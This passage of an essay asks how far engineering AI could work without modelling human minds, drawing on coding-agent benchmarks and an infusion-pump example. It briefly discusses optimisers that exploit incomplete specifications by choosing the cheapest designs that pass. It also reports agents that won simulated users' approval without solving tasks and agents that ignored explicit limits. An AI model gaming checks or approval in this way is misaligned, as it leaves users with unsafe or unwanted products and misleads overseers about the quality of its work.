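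A fairer measure is the F1 score, which combines the share of "closed" answers that were correct with the share of truly "closed" entries that the network found. Always answering "open" scores zero, and the network scored 33.3 per cent. It had learned only a little about false beliefs, even though it was given the right answers to learn from. It did better on other agents' desires. An agent rewarded only for soup would presumably learn to track false beliefs only if its task depended heavily on them.

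A developer who wants an engineering system that doesn't model minds therefore needs to consider the training task as well as remove human text. A system that designs trusses alone in a simulator has no other agents to model. A system that learns to run a team of AI agents, deciding which one should check the welds and which should calculate the loads, is in much the same position as Mon-Williams and colleagues' cook. It will probably learn what each agent is good at. If the agents work from different versions of the drawings, it may also learn to track which version each one has.

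### How broad are these systems?

Every system here that learned without human text works in a narrow field. AlphaFold can't forecast the weather, and AlphaZero needed a separate network for each game. Jha and colleagues' generator produces an enormous number of kitchens, but they all share the same rules and reward. No system trained without human text has come close to handling the range of problems an engineer works on in a single day.

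The strongest general results of 2026 in mathematics came from systems built on language models. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about the equations that describe how fluids flow. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) that some 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. This matters for separability because such agents are first trained on human writing, including all that it contains about people.

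This doesn't prove that broad technical ability requires human text. Text may just be the easiest way to get it. A large collection of text covers steel, semiconductors, plumbing and algebra in one format, and a network can learn from all of it with a single objective. Without text, developers would need, for each field, a separate source of problems and a program that can check the answers.

Some fields of engineering, such as truss design, would suit the approach DeepMind used for geometry. One program could generate spans, loads and grades of steel, another could calculate the forces in each proposed design, and a network could learn from millions of attempts. The network might design trusses better than any person, and it would have had no reason to learn that people have beliefs. But it would be unable to read a building code, and the developer would have to start again with a new simulator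 for circuits or pumps. Nobody seems to have combined enough of these systems to find out whether a general engineer would emerge, or whether the combined system would have to learn about other agents in the process.

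## How much engineering can be done without understanding people?

A system that didn't understand people could do most of the calculation and design in an engineering project, and much of the testing, if somebody else had already decided exactly what the product must do. But requests and specifications nearly always leave something out. Experiments on coding agents (language models that edit and run programs by themselves) give some idea of how much worse these agents perform when a request is incomplete, and how much of that loss a separate component that models the user can recover.

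### An infusion pump, from request to instructions

An infusion pump pushes a drug into a patient's vein at a steady rate. Suppose a hospital wants a new model because nurses keep overriding the dose limits on the old one. The table lists some questions that would come up at each stage.

| Stage | Question | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Finding out what is needed | Why do nurses override the limits? | What people believe and want |
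| Writing the specification | How loud must the alarm be to carry into the corridor? | General facts about people |
| Writing the specification | Is a lighter pump worth a shorter battery life? | What people want |
| Calculation and design | How fast must the motor turn to deliver 15 ml an hour? | Neither |
| Calculation and design | How far apart must the keys be for gloved fingers? | General facts about people |
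| Testing | Does the flow stay within 5 per cent of the setting? | Neither |
| Predicting misuse | What will a nurse do who thinks the alarm is false? | What people believe and want |
| Explaining the result | What will someone used to the old pump misunderstand? | What people believe and want |

General facts about people, such as how well they hear or how fast they react, are part of a human model but don't require theory of mind. An engineer can look them up in a table, just as they would look up the strength of steel.

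The pump itself also has to do a calculation. Doctors often order a drug by body weight, and the pump converts the order into a flow:

flow (ml per hour) = dose (µg per kg per minute) × weight (kg) × 60 / concentration (µg per ml)

For a dose of 5, a weight of 80 kg and a concentration of 1,600, the flow is 15 ml an hour. If a nurse thinks the weight should be in pounds and enters 176, the pump calculates 33 ml an hour and the patient gets 2.2 times the intended dose, even though every part of the pump has worked to its specification. To foresee this, somebody has to imagine a person with a false belief about the screen. The remedy is then ordinary engineering, such as displaying the weight in both units and waiting for the nurse to confirm it.

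Engineers can find mistakes they didn't foresee by giving a prototype to twenty nurses and counting the errors, and counting takes no theory of mind. But somebody has to choose which situations to test. If all twenty nurses happen to think in kilograms, the trial won't reveal the mistakes that nurses who think in pounds would make.

Measurement can also let an engineer predict what people will do without reasoning about their minds. If the pump sounds its alarm at a lower pressure, it detects a blocked tube sooner, but a patient's bent arm will set it off more often, and nurses may start silencing it without looking. An engineer could predict this by thinking about what the nurses will come to believe about the alarm, or by using a curve that shows how often people respond to alarms as the share of false ones rises. With a good enough curve, a system with no theory of mind would predict this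 just as well, at least for pumps and wards like those the data came from. Theory of mind is most useful for predicting mistakes that nobody has measured yet.

### Moving the problem to whoever writes the specification

Suppose the specification is a list of checks that a program can run, and the hospital would be happy with any design that passes them all. One check might require the screen to show the weight in both kilograms and pounds. Somebody had to understand nurses to write that check, but a system can design a screen that passes it without knowing why it is there. So when a specification is complete and checkable, its author still needs theory of mind, but the designer doesn't.

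The obvious objection is that no specification is complete, which matters more for a powerful designer than for a weak one. Suppose that 99 in 100 designs that pass the checks are acceptable. A system that picked one at random would nearly always pick an acceptable design, but a real system would look for the cheapest or the lightest. Features that nobody thought to require usually add cost or weight, so the cheapest or lightest designs that pass will tend to lack them. For example, the specification for a hospital pump might not require it to keep its settings while a nurse changes the battery. A human engineer would include that feature anyway, guessing that the hospital would want it.

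A program can find some of the gaps in a specification. If the battery can be full or low, the door open or closed, and the tube clear or blocked, there are eight combinations. If the specification covers only six, a program can list the other two so that someone can decide what should happen. But it can combine only the conditions that somebody has listed, and that list is unlikely to include "the nurse thinks the weight is in pounds."

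Whether a specification is complete also depends on who reads it. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) calls a software task underspecified if it lacks information an expert would need to produce a successful solution. Experts fill many small gaps without noticing, partly because they know what people who write such requests usually mean. A specification that is complete by this standard might therefore be incomplete for a system that knew everything about pumps but nothing about hospitals.

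### Work with an answer key

Language models are improving rapidly at work that a program can check. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gives them tasks that people have also completed and rates each task by how long people took. In METR's original results, the length of the tasks that the best models could complete doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated these results with much longer tasks and found that progress was still rapid.

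Models do less well when success is a matter of judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR also asked the models to design new tests for AI systems, and that its staff didn't consider any of the tests useful. The models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks.

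They base this partly on *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), which gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made little progress on the questions, and the original authors rejected both papers the agents wrote.

Most of the agents' failures don't look like failures to understand people, even though success on an open-ended task more or less depends on somebody's judgement. In the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, the researchers describe agents that gave up promising ideas after trying them on poor data, left more than half of their budget for model use unspent, and ignored explicit limits on the length of the paper. When the agents reviewed their own drafts, they raised many of the objections that the experts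 later made, so they could apparently anticipate the critics quite well. But they couldn't fix the research, and mostly added caveats instead. They also misjudged how good a paper has to be to get published, which might partly be a failure to understand reviewers, but judging that also takes a lot of scientific knowledge. All of this is tentative, because there were only two papers and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them.

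Another, simpler explanation for the gap is that developers can train models by reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answers. The research group Epoch AI found that the acceleration in AI progress was concentrated in two such areas, programming and mathematics. Such training would produce a gap even if none of the tasks had anything to do with people.

To tell the explanations apart, researchers would need tasks of four kinds:

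| | Easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| *Not about people* | Does the pump's flow stay within 5 per cent? | Which new pumping mechanism deserves ten years of research? |
| *About people* | Which of two screens led to more mistakes in a trial? | Why don't the nurses trust the pump? |

If weak theory of mind causes the gap, models should have trouble with the whole bottom row, including the question about screens, which has a definite answer. If the cause is a shortage of checkable answers to train on, they should have trouble with the right-hand column, including the pumping mechanism. Comparing coding with open-ended research can't show which cause is right, because the two also differ in difficulty, length and much else.

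### The same task with a vaguer request

A cleaner comparison keeps the task the same and changes only the request. Vijayvargiya and colleagues did this with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real reports of problems in open-source software. For each report, an agent must change the program to pass a set of tests. People had already removed reports that were too vague to act on, so the researchers created vague versions by having GPT-4o shorten each remaining report. This removed much of the detail, particularly code snippets and error messages.

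Each agent then worked with the full report, with the short report and no chance to ask questions, and with the short report and instructions to question a simulated user who had the full one. All six models did best with the full report and worst with the short one alone. Asking questions raised the success rate by up to 74 per cent, but not to the level reached with the full report. When they could ask questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89 per cent of its full-report success rate and Llama 3.1 70B only 54 per cent.

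In a second experiment, the agents could decide whether to ask. When told to ask if anything was unclear, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to ask on 44 per cent of the short reports. When told that asking was critical, it failed to ask on 18 per cent, and it asked needlessly on only 3 per cent of the full reports. Qwen 3 Coder, which does about as well as Claude Sonnet 4 on the original benchmark, never asked, whatever the instructions.

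The models seem equally good at engineering but differ in how much they try to find out what the user wants. Qwen evidently could question a user, because when the first experiment forced it to ask, it asked about six questions per task and extracted more information than any other model. Perhaps it didn't ask unless forced because its training had rewarded finishing tasks and never rewarded asking about them.

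Asking a good question did take some understanding of the user. DeepSeek-v2 often asked about details of the code that a user reporting a bug wouldn't know. Claude's Sonnet models searched the code first and then asked about things the user would have seen, such as how the program was misbehaving. This is a modest form of theory of mind, since it requires working out what another person knows. But the simulated user was honest and held no false beliefs, and the missing information was mostly technical. Noticing that a bug report has no error message is closer to noticing that a drawing has no scale than to working out what a client means by "feel safe". The experiment is therefore a much better measure of how much incomplete requests hurt performance than of how much theory of mind helps.

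Real users often change their minds or remember things late. In *SWE-INTERACT* (2026), a simulated user starts with incomplete instructions, then adds requirements, inspects the work and asks for revisions. This roughly halved the success rates of the strongest models, although the finished program had to pass the same tests. The models usually found out most of what the user wanted. Missing information was rarely the only cause of failure, because the models also introduced bugs and forgot earlier requirements as feedback accumulated. Much of the drop came from difficulty keeping track of a changing specification, which a system would have to do even if the changes came from a file rather than a person.

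### One system to interpret, another to solve

If interpreting a request and solving the resulting problem are separate jobs, different systems can do them. *ToM-SWE* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) pairs a coding agent with a second agent whose only job is to model the user. After each session, the second agent adds the user's goals and working preferences to a lasting profile. When a request is unclear, the coding agent can query the second agent, which reads the profile and any relevant past sessions and replies with suggestions in plain text.

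To test the pair, Zhou and colleagues built 15 profiles from 453 real sessions between developers and coding agents, and gave each profile to a simulated user. The problems again came from SWE-bench Verified, with vague requests in place of the full reports. Some users answered only one question and got annoyed if asked more. The table shows the results with Claude Sonnet 4 as the coding agent.

| Arrangement | Problems solved (%) |
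|---|---|
| Coding agent alone | 18.1 |
| One agent doing both jobs (100 problems only) | 27.2 |
| Coding agent with a separate user-modelling agent | 59.7 |

(The paper's introduction gives 13.5 and 57.4 for the top and bottom rows, which hardly affects the comparison.) Vijayvargiya and colleagues' test uses shortened reports and provides no history to learn from. The improvement there was much smaller, from 51.9 to 63.4 per cent.

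Access to past sessions alone didn't help Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose coding score fell from 18.7 to 14.4 per cent when it could search the raw records. Zhou and colleagues think a single agent has trouble managing so much material about the user and the code together. An interpreter can digest the records first so that the coder doesn't have to, and the interpreter can be quite weak. With the small model GPT-5 nano in that role, the pair solved 38 per cent of a sample of problems, for about two cents a session.

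These figures are hard to apply to real users because the users were simulated. GPT-5 played them and had also rewritten their past sessions to fit the profiles, so their habits may have been unusually easy to infer. The tests check only whether the program works, not whether it suits the user's taste, so the profile presumably helped mostly by showing the agent how to get missing details from a particular person. In a three-week trial, 17 professional developers accepted 74 per cent of the interpreter's suggestions unchanged and another 12 per cent after changes. This is encouraging, but the trial had no comparison group. Typical suggestions were to add tests for a new function or to keep changes small. These reflect a person's habits and preferences, which the interpreter could learn without tracking false beliefs.

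The interpreter also raised the rate at which simulated users gave a high rating to an agent that hadn't solved the problem, from 8.8 to 21.5 per cent. Zhou and colleagues read 44 of these cases and concluded that the users were rewarding careful work and clear communication, and hadn't been misled about the result. Still, judging these agents by approval alone would have overestimated how much the interpreter improved their engineering.

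This arrangement divides the jobs without separating the abilities. The coding agent, Claude Sonnet 4, had learned about people from human writing like any other language model, and it had to understand the suggestions and decide when to ask for them. Nobody has tried the arrangement with a strong coder that lacks theory of mind, because no such general coder exists. The nearest examples are narrow systems such as AlphaFold, which biologists use once they have decided which protein matters. People who, for safety reasons, want a solver that knows little about minds would need something like AlphaFold for all of engineering.

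### What gets lost at the handover

Suppose the interpreter tells the solver that the pump's battery must last eight hours. The solver finds that a four-hour battery would make the pump 40 per cent lighter, but rejects it because it doesn't meet the requirement. The hospital might have been happy with the lighter pump, because nurses use the battery only when they move patients between wards, which never takes more than two hours. Somebody had copied the eight-hour figure from the old pump's brochure. The solver missed a better design because it was given the requirement without the reason for it.

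If the interpreter also passes on enough of the reasons, the solver ends up with a good deal of information about people, because the reasons are mostly about what people want and what they do all day.

Alternatively, the solver could return several designs and let the interpreter choose. It might offer an eight-hour pump, a lighter four-hour pump, and two others. The interpreter picks one without explaining why, which gives the solver at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits about what the hospital wants. If the solver keeps no memory between projects, it will never learn much about hospitals this way.

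This works only if the descriptions of the designs include the things people care about. If the lighter pump has a whining motor that keeps patients awake, and nobody asked the solver to report noise, the interpreter will choose that pump without the information it needed. A prototype on a real ward would soon reveal the mistake, so the arrangement suits products that people can try before anyone depends on them, and is much less suitable for a bridge or a dam.

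Handovers also take time. If people do the interpreting, they limit how much a fast solver can speed up the project. AI as Normal Technology makes a similar point about AI research using Amdahl's law, a formula from computing. If a fraction *f* of the work becomes *s* times faster and the rest stays the same,

overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f* / *s*)

If the solver is a hundred times faster than a human engineer and can do 60 per cent of the work on the pump, the whole project goes about 2.5 times faster. If it can do 90 per cent, the project goes about nine times faster. These shares are guesses, and they would vary widely between a pump for nurses and a bracket for a satellite. A second AI could do the interpreting more quickly, as in ToM-SWE, but it would need the theory of mind that the developer had kept out of the solver.
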